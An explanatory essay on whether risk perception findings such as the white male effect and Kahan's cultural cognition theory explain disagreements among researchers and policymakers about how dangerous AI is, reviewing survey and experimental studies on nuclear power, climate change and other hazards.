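# Do risk perception findings such as the white male effect explain divisions within AI safety?

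## What divisions are to be explained, and what does risk perception research offer?

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Some put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity near zero, while others who have read the same papers and used the same systems put it near certainty. They usually mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. The probability a person assigns to that outcome is informally called "P(doom)".

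If equally informed people differ this much, something other than information must account for part of the difference. Risk perception research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge hazards, offers one possible explanation. Since the 1970s, researchers have surveyed people about nuclear power, pesticides, handguns and hundreds of other things, and have sometimes been able to predict the answers from who the respondents are. Two of their ideas are most relevant here. The white male effect is the survey finding that white men, on average, rate many hazards as less risky than women and non-white men do. Cultural cognition is the legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. Whether either idea explains disagreement about AI is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between disputes.

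### Four divisions

The most public dispute is between AI researchers who fear catastrophe and those who do not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger that AI might take control from humans. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called such fears ridiculous. The dispute predates today's systems. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) already drew lessons from a "battle" over whether the subject deserved debate.

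A different dispute concerns which dangers deserve attention. "AI safety" in the broad sense covers all work on the dangers of AI, but in the narrow sense it means work on preventing loss of control and catastrophe. People in the narrow field often clash with people in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable automated decisions. In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and passed over the harm companies were already doing. People often voice the worry that sensational future scenarios distract from present problems, according to the University of Zurich's announcement of an experiment on it by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi.

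Policymakers disagree over whether to limit AI or speed it up. In September 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to hold a licence. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance, also a Republican, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Hawley and Vance belong to the same party, so party alone does not explain where the three stand. An official who wants to speed AI up may still think it dangerous, but fear a rival country more.

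The narrow safety field is divided over how likely disaster is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the problem since the early 2000s, thinks disaster is almost certain on the present course. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. The two have debated at length in writing, so each knows the other's arguments. Both are also American men from the same small intellectual community, so gender and nationality can't explain their disagreement.

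### The dispute over nuclear power

Risk perception research grew out of an earlier disagreement over nuclear energy. In the 1960s engineers promised that it would be clean and safe, the public turned against it, and officials wanted to know why. Many assumed that people lacked the facts. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from what society already tolerated, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues instead asked people directly which risks they found acceptable.

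In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some participants ranked the items by the risk of dying from them, then scored the least risky item 10, an item twice as risky 20, and so on. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales describing the character of its risk. In this approach, called the psychometric paradigm, psychologists measure the qualities that people see in a hazard and test which of them are associated with high risk ratings.

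Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans, whom they recruited online in 2013. The items came out in much the same order of risk as 35 years earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). Their averages for three of the items show how the method separates hazards:

| Scale (meaning of 1 → meaning of 7) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
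|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary → involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 3.86 |
| Immediate → delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | 5.74 |
| Known to those exposed → not known | 3.59 | 2.14 | 3.89 |
| Known to science → not known | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Uncontrollable → controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | 3.52 |
| New → old | 3.73 | 5.70 | 4.90 |
| Kills one at a time → kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.01 |
| Common → dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
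| Certain not to be fatal → certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 3.19 |
| *Perceived risk (open-ended, least risky item = 10)* | *64* | *50* | *20* |

Several of these scales are correlated. Hazards that kill many people at once also tend to inspire dread, and scientists tend to know less about hazards that the people exposed do not understand. Factor analysis, which replaces correlated measures with a few underlying dimensions, reduced the nine scales to two. "Dread risk" combines catastrophic and fatal consequences with a gut feeling of dread and, in later studies, with lack of control and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects, hard to observe and poorly understood. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presented such work as a way to help policymakers anticipate how the public would respond to a hazard.

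*Rating the Risks*, by the same group, also compared laypeople with experts. League members and students ranked nuclear power first among the 30 items, members of a business club ranked it eighth, and experts on risk judged it much less risky than any of these groups did. The experts' ratings followed estimates of annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year. Lay ratings followed those estimates only moderately and depended heavily on dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the number of deaths people expected in a disastrous year.

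Part of this gap was a disagreement about facts. Almost 40% of lay respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, while the official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. Another part was a disagreement about what should count as risk. Experts and laypeople gave nuclear power much the same scores on the nine scales, and both saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable and dreaded, but those scores were unrelated to the experts' ratings of risk. Two people can therefore agree on what a technology is like and still disagree on how risky to call it, and this may also be true of AI.

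Experts sometimes see more risk than the public does. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, reported that most radiation experts see less risk than the public does in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and in radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally from the ground. Even where experts see less risk, their knowledge may not be the reason, because people already at ease with nuclear power may have been more likely to become nuclear engineers. That would be a selection effect, a pattern produced by who enters a group rather than by how membership changes their beliefs.

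### Where AI would fall

AI as its critics picture it would score high on the dread dimension, because a system that escaped control could harm very many people at once, most of whom would have had no say in building it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, citing irreversible steps and rare but potentially catastrophic outcomes. AI would also score high on unknown risk, because it is new, its worst effects lie in the future, and even its developers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs. The same paper names this opacity as a danger in itself, and adds that AI spreads faster than nuclear technology because it needs no rare materials.

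This places AI in the same corner as nuclear power, the most dreaded item on the 1978 list, but only for one picture of AI. An AI spell checker is voluntary, familiar and unlikely to kill anyone, and probably belongs near home appliances. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that people's perceptions depend on whether they have AI in general or a specific application in mind. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* ties dread to the importance of the task the AI performs. So two respondents who answer the same question about "AI" may be rating different hazards.

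By 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought that science understood nuclear power well (2.47 on the seven-point scale), but they still dreaded it (5.28). If AI follows the same course, its score for unknown risk could fall as people get used to it, while they continue to dread it.

### Three things that surveys measure

Surveys about AI ask at least three kinds of question, and an explanation that works for one may fail for another.

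A *general attitude* is an overall feeling for or against AI, such as whether a person is more excited than worried. It mixes expected benefits with expected harms. *Concern about a particular harm* is about a named outcome, such as job losses or a cyberattack. For example, in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), experts and US voters rated 18 scenarios separately for likelihood and impact. A *stated probability of catastrophe*, or P(doom), is the probability a person assigns to a single extreme event. It means little without a definition of the event and a deadline, since 10% by 2050 and 10% at any time in the future are different forecasts.

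These answers can differ within one person. Someone may love using AI, worry about its effect on elections and put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. Someone else may dread an outcome and still think it improbable, as many people do with nuclear war. Even two questions about the same harm can give different results. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 when experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth by rated severity. Some of that difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, but all of them chose top concerns from the full list.

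People's general attitude toward a technology can also affect their answers about its harms. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes how, across many technologies, people who think a technology is useful also tend to think it is safe. This pattern may not show up when different people rate risks and benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber used separate raters and found no relation between average risk and average benefit across the 30 items. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) had the same 382 people rate both and found a very strong inverse relation. A person who reports little concern about a given AI harm may therefore be partly reporting that they like AI.

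### Explained variance

Researchers use explained variance to report what share of the differences between people's answers a factor such as gender or expertise accounts for statistically. Suppose eight people rate the danger of a technology from 0 to 10. The four men answer 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the four women answer 3, 3, 9 and 9. The men average 4, the women 6 and the whole group 5.

Squaring each answer's distance from 5 and adding up the squares gives a total disagreement of 80. Replacing every answer with the average for that person's gender makes all the men's answers 4 and all the women's 6. Each answer is then one point from 5, so the squares add up to 8. Gender therefore explains 8/80, or 10%, of the variance.

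So a sizeable gap of two points out of ten still leaves 90% of the disagreement unexplained, and two of the men see more danger than two of the women. When a study reports a correlation, squaring it gives the share of variance explained, so a correlation of 0.2 explains 4% of the variance. The share explained also depends on who is in the sample (in a group made up only of men, gender explains nothing), and it does not show that the factor causes the difference.

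Risk perception studies can explain a very high share of variance, but the share depends on what they are explaining. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The nine classic scales explained 81.8% of the variance in average perceived risk, although one dimension accounted for most of that and the division into dread and unknown looked too simple. Averaging over respondents removes the differences between them, so this figure measures only how well the scales explain why people on the whole fear one hazard more than another. For individual answers, Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, put the explained variance at only around 20%.

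Some of that fall may come from comparing people instead of hazards. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that most studies that stopped averaging also made this switch, so nobody could tell which change had lowered the figure. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) suggested that the classic model might also account for differences among people. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found the two dimensions clearly in averaged data, but only modest support for them in individual answers.

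All four divisions over AI are differences between people judging the same technology. People may worry more about AI than about X-rays partly because AI looks dreadful and unknown, but that does not explain why Hinton worries about AI more than LeCun does. For that, researchers need facts about the people themselves, and early findings on those were mixed. Savage (1993) cited surveys of about 500 people each in Connecticut and Arizona in which education, political leaning and gender had little effect on attitudes to risk, although women generally favoured more safety regulation than men did.

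## What is the white male effect, and where does it hold?

By the early 1990s, several dozen studies had found that women rate hazards as riskier than men do, but few researchers had looked at race. One of them, Savage, reported that Black Americans felt more threatened than white Americans by plane crashes, house fires, car accidents and stomach cancer. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) considered race and gender together and found that white men differed from everyone else. This pattern became known as the white male effect.

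### The original survey

In a national telephone survey in the winter of 1992–93, 1,512 English-speaking Americans rated the health risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the American public. The hazards included nuclear power, pesticides, smoking, suntanning, radon and floods. The researchers coded the answers as 1 ("almost no health risk"), 2 ("slight"), 3 ("moderate") or 4 ("high") and averaged them into an index. White men averaged about 2.8, while white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women each averaged 3.1 or more.

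White men gave significantly lower risk ratings than white women on all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one, stress. White men were much less likely than others to call suntanning, stress, nuclear power or nuclear waste a "high" risk, but only slightly less likely to say so of medical X-rays or computer screens.

Being a white man had a correlation of 0.33 with the index, so it explained about 11% of the variance. The coefficient was still 0.31 after the researchers controlled for education, income, age, political leaning, children at home, sense of control over health risks and views on technology. White men made up about 41% of respondents and more than two-thirds of the quarter with the lowest scores, but some also scored near the top.

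Only 214 respondents identified as something other than white, and only eight of those were Asian men, so the "nonwhite" averages mainly describe Black and Hispanic Americans.

### How distinct are the low-risk men?

To find out which white men were responsible for the gap, Flynn and colleagues removed white men one at a time, starting with the lowest score, until those who remained had the same average as everyone else. This took 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. Later accounts give smaller figures for this 1994 study. *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, by Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), gives 30%, and *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, a 2005 draft by Kahan and colleagues, gives around a third.

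Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, applied the same procedure to a second national survey, from 1997–98, and ended up with 48% of white men. In both surveys the low-risk men had more education and money than other respondents, and were more conservative:

| | Low-risk white men, 1992–93 | Everyone else, 1992–93 | Low-risk white men, 1997–98 | Everyone else, 1997–98 |
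|---|---|---|---|---|
| College or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% | 46.0% | 26.7% |
| Household income above $50,000 (1992–93) or $45,000 (1997–98) | 32.1% | 21.0% | 58.3% | 33.2% |
| Politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% | 45.3% | 34.3% |
| Disagree that the world needs a more equal distribution of wealth | 42.7% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 24.3% |
| Disagree that local people should be able to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% | 46.8% | 15.3% |

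The low-risk men of 1992–93 also trusted the people in charge more. About 63% of them trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40% of everyone else. Government and industry were trusted to manage the risks of technology by 48% of the low-risk men and 31% of everyone else. These differences are tendencies. More than half of the low-risk men had no college degree, and more than half were not conservative.

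The selection procedure can't show that these men are a discrete class, though researchers have often described them as one. Whenever one group has a lower average than another, removing its lowest scorers will eventually bring the rest up to the other group's level. Suppose there were no special subgroup, and white men's scores formed the same bell curve as everyone else's, shifted down by the gap in the 1992–93 survey. The procedure would still pick out about 44% of white men, close to the 40% that Flynn and colleagues found. The scores are therefore compatible with white men in general scoring slightly lower.

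Another 124 people who were not white men, 101 of them white women, also scored below the highest-scoring member of the low-risk group. Flynn and colleagues did not report whether these people were also conservative and trusting. If they were, the attitudes in the table would be typical of people who see little risk, whatever their race or gender.

### Groups and hazards that break the pattern

Interviewers for the 1997–98 survey deliberately called extra Black, Hispanic and Asian households and reached 1,204 adults in all. White men again gave the lowest ratings overall. But *Sociopolitical Determinants of Perceived Risk, 1998* (Slovic, 2013) reports that Asian men rated six items lower than white men did, and that ratings varied considerably among Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The earlier survey included only eight Asian men, so it could hardly have shown these differences.

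Nonwhite women stood out for their high risk ratings. Satterfield and colleagues found that they rated 11 of 19 hazards higher than white women did. The gap between men and women also varied among minority groups. Black and Hispanic women rated 13 of the 19 hazards higher than men in their own group did, while Asian women did so for only five.

The later survey also complicates the idea that low risk ratings go with trust in authority. White men trusted the managers of technology more than others did, but trusted government less. The 1992–93 question asked about government and industry together, so it could not separate the two.

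In a later comparison of four ethnic groups in the United States, Taiwanese-American men and white men both rated health and technology risks low and preferred individualist to egalitarian values. White men did not, however, rate the risks of financial activities unusually low. Kahan's research group argued in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2012) that white men with hierarchical and individualist values can be expected to see high business taxes as a danger to society. A survey that included more hazards of that kind might find a smaller effect, or none.

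These exceptions help to rule out the possibility that the effect arises only because white men avoid the top of any rating scale. If it did, they would give low ratings to every kind of risk.

### Rival explanations

If biology made men less fearful, nonwhite men should differ from nonwhite women about as much as white men differ from white women. Flynn and colleagues saw almost no such difference and concluded that biology mattered less than social position. But with only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, they could easily have missed a moderate gap. The 1997–98 survey included more than twice as many nonwhite respondents. In it, nonwhite women gave significantly higher risk ratings than nonwhite men on 10 of 19 hazards, although only two of those differences survived a stricter test. So a gender gap probably exists among minorities, but it is smaller and less consistent than a purely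 biological cause would suggest.

White men might also be more willing to take risks in general. In *The racial and ethnic gap in behavioral measures rivals the gender gap*, Dariel, Ham and colleagues (2026) had 2,468 American adults choose one of nine lotteries for real money, in which a higher expected payoff came with more risk. On the resulting scale, men were 9.9% more tolerant of risk than women, and white people were 9.2% more tolerant than Black or Hispanic people. Black men and Black women did not differ, which again counts against a simple biological cause. This is good evidence that the demographic pattern extends to behaviour, but people can be more willing to take a risk without believing that the danger is smaller.

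Several facts count against another explanation, that women and minorities know less about science and technology and fear what they don't understand. Women also gave higher risk ratings than men to AIDS and alcohol, which require no technical knowledge to understand. Controlling for education hardly reduced the gap, and female physical scientists see more risk in nuclear technologies than their male colleagues do. Knowledge should also bring people closer to expert opinion on every hazard. White men rated nuclear power, radon and medical X-rays as less risky than other people did. This put them closer to radiation experts on nuclear power but further from them on radon and X-rays, which those experts fear more than the public does.

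Flynn and colleagues preferred an explanation based on power. White men may feel safer because they run and profit from many of the industries and technologies that create hazards, while women and nonwhite men have less say and benefit less. If so, the gap should be wide for industrial technologies and narrow for hazards that nobody runs or profits from. The wide gap for nuclear power fits this prediction, but the wide gap for suntanning doesn't, and white men also rated storms and floods as less risky than white women did. The researchers acknowledged that their data could not fully test the idea.

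A slightly different explanation is that people with worse health care, less money or more pollution nearby are more vulnerable to the same hazard, and may rate its risk higher for that reason. This could explain higher ratings for floods as well as reactors, since a flood does more harm to people who cannot afford to move or rebuild.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about AI. If perceived risk depends mainly on power, people who build and own AI systems should see less danger in them, whatever their race or gender. If it depends more on vulnerability, people who expect to lose work or could not easily contest an automated decision should be the most worried.

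### Testing vulnerability

Satterfield and colleagues measured vulnerability in the 1997–98 survey with six questions, including whether respondents often felt discriminated against, had little control over risks to their health, or had good medical care. Four more asked about environmental injustice, such as whether hazardous facilities are more common in minority communities. Among respondents who scored high on both sets, white men's ratings were mixed in with everyone else's, and the white male effect largely disappeared. But this group included only 34 white men.

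In the full sample, gender and race alone explained 12.8% of the variance in risk ratings. Vulnerability and beliefs about injustice together explained 16.7%, and adding gender and race raised the total to 23.5%. Gender contributed 5.8 percentage points of that increase, and race contributed less than one. So feeling vulnerable accounts for much of the difference between white and nonwhite Americans, but for little of the difference between men and women.

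White women's answers suggest why. About 21% of them said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men and roughly 50% of nonwhite men and women. By this measure, white women felt nearly as secure as white men, but they still saw more risk.

The measures are also partly circular. Someone who says they have little control over risks to their health has already said something about how risky the world seems, so some correlation with risk ratings is built in. Evidence on where people live avoids this problem. Satterfield and colleagues cite work by Greenberg and Schneider, who found that men in neighbourhoods with several hazards were as worried as the women there. This suggests men's lower ratings elsewhere depend partly on how safe their surroundings are.

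Part of the remaining gender gap may come from differences in how men and women interpret the questions. Satterfield and colleagues cite research by Gustafson in which men took "violent crime" to mean physical assault, while women thought mainly of rape. In *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) noted that gender and race still predict risk ratings after accounting for feelings of vulnerability. They proposed that white men who rate risks as low are defending their group's values.

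### Whose ratings are more accurate?

If vulnerability explains the gap, the low risk ratings may be the mistaken ones, although officials who tried to calm the public with statistics treated them as correct. Respondents were rating the risk to the American public as a whole, and people from clean, well-served neighbourhoods may underestimate the risks elsewhere in the country. In the 1992–93 survey, 45% of white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of nonwhite respondents.

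Conversely, someone who lives beside a refinery may overestimate the danger to the average American. Neither survey compared people's ratings with records of illness or death, and a rating such as "moderate" has no correct value to check it against. Expert opinion suggests that white men rated the risk from radon too low and that other people rated the risk from nuclear power too high. Whether a rating is low or high therefore doesn't show how well the person judged the risk.

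### Outside the United States

Women see more risk than men in several other countries. In a Canadian survey from the early 1990s, which Flynn and colleagues cite, women rated 37 of 38 hazards as riskier than men did, the exception being heart pacemakers.

Sweden is the best-known counterexample. In a 2005 national survey of 1,472 people, men and women did not differ significantly in perceived risk, while people with a foreign background saw more risk than natives did. Differences between men and women may depend on the kind of risk. Using Swedish surveys from 2005 and 2008, Olofsson and Öhman (2015), in *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*, found that men rated known and dreaded risks lower than women did, and controlled risks higher. These opposite differences can cancel out in an overall average, so the absence of a gap in 2005 may partly reflect the mix of hazards. Gender still seems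 to matter less in Sweden than in the United States. A popular interpretation is that Swedish women and men are too equal for a gap to arise, whereas immigrants still face discrimination, but evidence from one country is not enough to establish that equality is the reason.

Elsewhere in Europe, the gender gap can be real but small. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* reports a survey of about 2,170 people in Germany and Greece on the electromagnetic fields that phones and other wireless devices emit. Women worried more than men, particularly in Greece. But gender accounted for only about 2% of the variance in worry, after allowing for the other factors in the study, while country of residence accounted for about 26%.

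The wording of the question also matters. *Masculinity, Perceived Vulnerability to COVID-19, and Adoption of Protective Behaviors* found that men worried less than women about how the disease would affect their health, but did not find the predicted gap in how likely people thought they were to catch it. Men were more likely than women to die of COVID-19, so actual vulnerability cannot explain why they worried less.

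The well-supported finding is therefore fairly narrow. On average, white men in the United States rate the risks of many health and technology hazards lower than other Americans do. The size of the difference varies with the hazard and the comparison group. It comes mainly from the white men who give the lowest ratings, and they may or may not form a distinct type.

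## Does cultural cognition explain how people judge risks?

Kahan and his colleagues proposed that white men who rate risks as low are defending their group's values. If so, values should account for the differences in risk perception that seem to come from race and gender. Testing this requires a measure of values that doesn't simply ask people what they fear, so Kahan's group adapted one from anthropology.

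### From cultural theory to two scales

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers that fit their idea of a good society. Calling an activity dangerous is a way to blame the people who do it and to justify restricting them. People who already disapprove of the activity therefore find it easier to believe in the danger than people whose way of life depends on the activity.

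Douglas had classified ways of life on two dimensions. "Grid" is how far a person's role and rank depend on fixed categories such as sex, class or family. "Group" is how far people rely on one another instead of fending for themselves. The book's main example was environmental danger. Egalitarians who value solidarity see commerce and industry as sources of inequality and selfishness, so they readily believe that factories and reactors do harm. Individualists resist this idea because it would lead to restrictions on markets, and people who favour hierarchy do so because they hear it as an accusation against those in charge.

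In the early 1990s Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, turned the theory into survey questions, with a separate scale for each outlook. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, describes two problems with these scales. Answers to the statements within a scale were often inconsistent, and the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory made no definite prediction. Kahan's group instead used two scales that each run between opposites, so that every respondent has a single position on a map. That position is the person's cultural worldview. Respondents say how strongly they agree with statements such as these:

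| End of the scale | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
| Egalitarianism | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." |
| Individualism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Communitarianism | "Sometimes government needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves." |

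Disputes over technology mostly set hierarchical individualists against egalitarian communitarians. Douglas expected people who were both hierarchical and individualist to be fatalists, resigned to whatever happened to them. Kahan saw no reason for this and instead gave the example of the American cowboy, who resents government interference but runs his own ranch by strict rank. Evidence about hierarchical individualists is therefore evidence about Kahan's version of the theory, and may have little bearing on Douglas's.

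### Identity-protective cognition

Douglas and Wildavsky explained beliefs about risk by their usefulness to a way of life, but this does not explain how individuals come to hold them. Kahan proposes that they do so through identity-protective cognition, in which people discount evidence that threatens their standing in a group they value. This is a form of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence partly to reach a conclusion one wants and not only to reach an accurate one.

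Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, illustrate the process with an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City. He depends on his coworkers for company and support, and they treat a relaxed view of climate change as a sign of belonging. If he starts to worry aloud about the climate, they may shun him. Being wrong about the climate does him no harm, because one person's opinion has no effect on it. He therefore has far more reason to agree with his coworkers than to be right. Without noticing it, he looks harder for flaws in evidence of warming than in evidence against it, and he trusts experts who seem to share his values. An English professor in Boston faces the opposite pressure, because her colleagues would think badly of her if she called the scientific consensus a hoax. Both are behaving sensibly as individuals,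 but a country full of such people will be slow to agree about a danger they all face.

People's beliefs about most facts never come to signal which group they belong to. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, note that Americans do not divide into opposing groups over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether phones emit harmful radiation. Cultural cognition theory therefore applies to a technology only once people associate opinions about it with particular groups.

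Cultural cognition also explains why men and women with the same values might differ. Among people with hierarchical values, men gain status from positions in industry and government, and women mainly from being mothers and homemakers. A claim that industry is dangerous threatens the men's status more than the women's, so hierarchical men should be the most dismissive of it.

### Testing the theory on the white male effect

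Kahan's group tested this in a telephone survey of 1,844 American adults in the summer of 2004, with extra interviews of African Americans. *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition* reports the results, but the figures below come from the earlier draft, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, which the group substantially revised before publication.

Respondents reacted to 32 worldview statements and judged the dangers of nuclear power, global warming and pollution. They also judged whether guns make people more or less safe and whether women who get abortions endanger their health. The researchers included abortion because the theory predicts a reversal there. Hierarchical people should play down environmental danger but see more danger in abortion, because legal abortion seems to them to devalue motherhood. Hierarchical women should see the most danger in it.

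Values differed sharply between demographic groups. Hierarchical individualists made up 49% of the white men, 31% of the white women, 11% of the Black women and 8% of the Black men. About half of the Black women and 58% of the Black men were egalitarian communitarians.

The researchers then estimated the race and gender gaps twice, first controlling for factors such as age, income, education and political leaning, and then also controlling for worldviews. In the table, a gap of 0 means no difference, and a positive number means Black respondents or women saw more danger.

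| Hazard | Variance explained, without → with worldviews | Race gap, without → with worldviews | Gender gap, without → with worldviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 21% → 27% | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.14 → 0.11 |
| Guns | 27% → 40% | 0.00 → −0.05 | 0.22 → 0.17 |
| Abortion | 18% → 21% | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.05 → 0.06 |

Controlling for worldviews eliminated the race gap in environmental concern, but only a small gap had remained after the other controls. For guns, controlling for political leaning and party had already eliminated the race gap. For abortion, controlling for worldviews did not change the race gap. The gender gap shrank for two of the hazards but did not disappear for any of them.

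When the researchers treated hierarchical white men as a separate group, the remaining gender gap in environmental concern was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that these men accounted for the whole white male effect. But the comparison is uneven because it sets aside hierarchical white men and keeps hierarchical women. Suppose that egalitarian women average 3.3 on a scale of perceived risk, hierarchical women average 2.8, and men in each camp score 0.2 lower than the women. If the camps are equally large, all women together average 3.05. With the hierarchical men set aside, the remaining men average 3.1. The gender gap disappears even though men see less risk than women in both camps.

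A better test is whether hierarchical values lowered men's concern more than women's, and they did. Among white hierarchical individualists, men rated environmental risk 0.29 points lower than women on a four-point scale. Among white egalitarian communitarians, the difference was 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. Among white egalitarian individualists, men's ratings were significantly lower than women's, by 0.18 points, at least before any controls. So the gap depends on values, but it isn't confined to one type of man as neatly as Kahan suggested in a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, where he wrote that less than a sixth of the population produced the whole effect.

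The theory also worked less well for Black respondents, whose ratings of environmental risk hardly varied with worldview. But the survey included only about 12 Black men who were hierarchical individualists, too few to show much.

The reversal on abortion is the most persuasive result. Hierarchical people saw more danger in abortion than egalitarians did, and among white respondents, hierarchical women saw more danger in it than hierarchical men did. This result, like white men's ordinary ratings of financial risks, is evidence against the idea that white men give every risk a low rating.

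Other researchers have found a similar pattern with different data. McCright and Dunlap's *Cool dudes* (2011) used ten Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010 and found that conservative white men were more likely than other Americans to deny climate change. But it measured political ideology instead of cultural worldview, so a purely partisan explanation fits the result equally well.

### The nanotechnology experiment

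Unlike climate change and guns, nanotechnology (the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules) was not political when researchers first surveyed people about it. About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it when Kahan's group ran an experiment with some 1,850 people. Some participants read a balanced account of its risks and benefits, while others read nothing.

The information moved people with different values in opposite directions. Without it, an estimated 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read it, the estimates were 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians.

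In the experiment, reading about nanotechnology also failed to make people more favourable to it overall. Earlier polls had suggested that the public would come to like it, because the few people who knew about it did. But those who already knew about it also rated nuclear power, genetically modified food, mad cow disease, guns and the internet as less risky than others did, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly have caused. Kahan reports that people who were both hierarchical and strongly individualist were more likely to have learned about nanotechnology already. This selection effect could make any new technology look safer to those who know it best.

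### Does skill widen the gap?

If people disagreed about risk because they didn't understand the science, those who understood it best would agree most. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2010 by asking 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and to answer questions on basic science and numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4.

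People with higher science and numeracy scores worried slightly more if they were egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less if they were hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the two groups was widest among the most skilled. The researchers saw this as a sign that people use their abilities to defend what their group believes.

However, the widening was very small. Skill alone explained 1% of the variance in concern about climate change, and adding worldviews raised this to 30%. Allowing the effect of worldview to grow with skill raised the rounded figure to 31%, but the published test statistics imply an increase of only about 0.3 percentage points.

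For nuclear power, by contrast, skill alone explained 9% of the variance, and worldviews added another 6 percentage points. More skilled people saw less risk, and the drop was only somewhat steeper among hierarchical individualists. Knowledge and values can therefore both affect how people judge a risk, and knowledge had the larger effect for nuclear power, which resembles AI in several ways.

A survey can't show what people do with their skills, so the 2017 study used an experiment. Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

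| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. Participants could wrongly conclude that it works if they looked only at the largest number in the table, the 223 users who got better. Other participants saw the same numbers as the results of banning concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked.

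Overall, 59% of participants answered wrongly. On the skin cream problem, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well, and 75% of the most numerate tenth were right. On the gun ban problem, only 57% of the most numerate were right, and their errors followed their politics. People whose politics fitted the correct answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics did not, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy. Numerate people mostly skipped the harder calculation unless the tempting answer went against their side.

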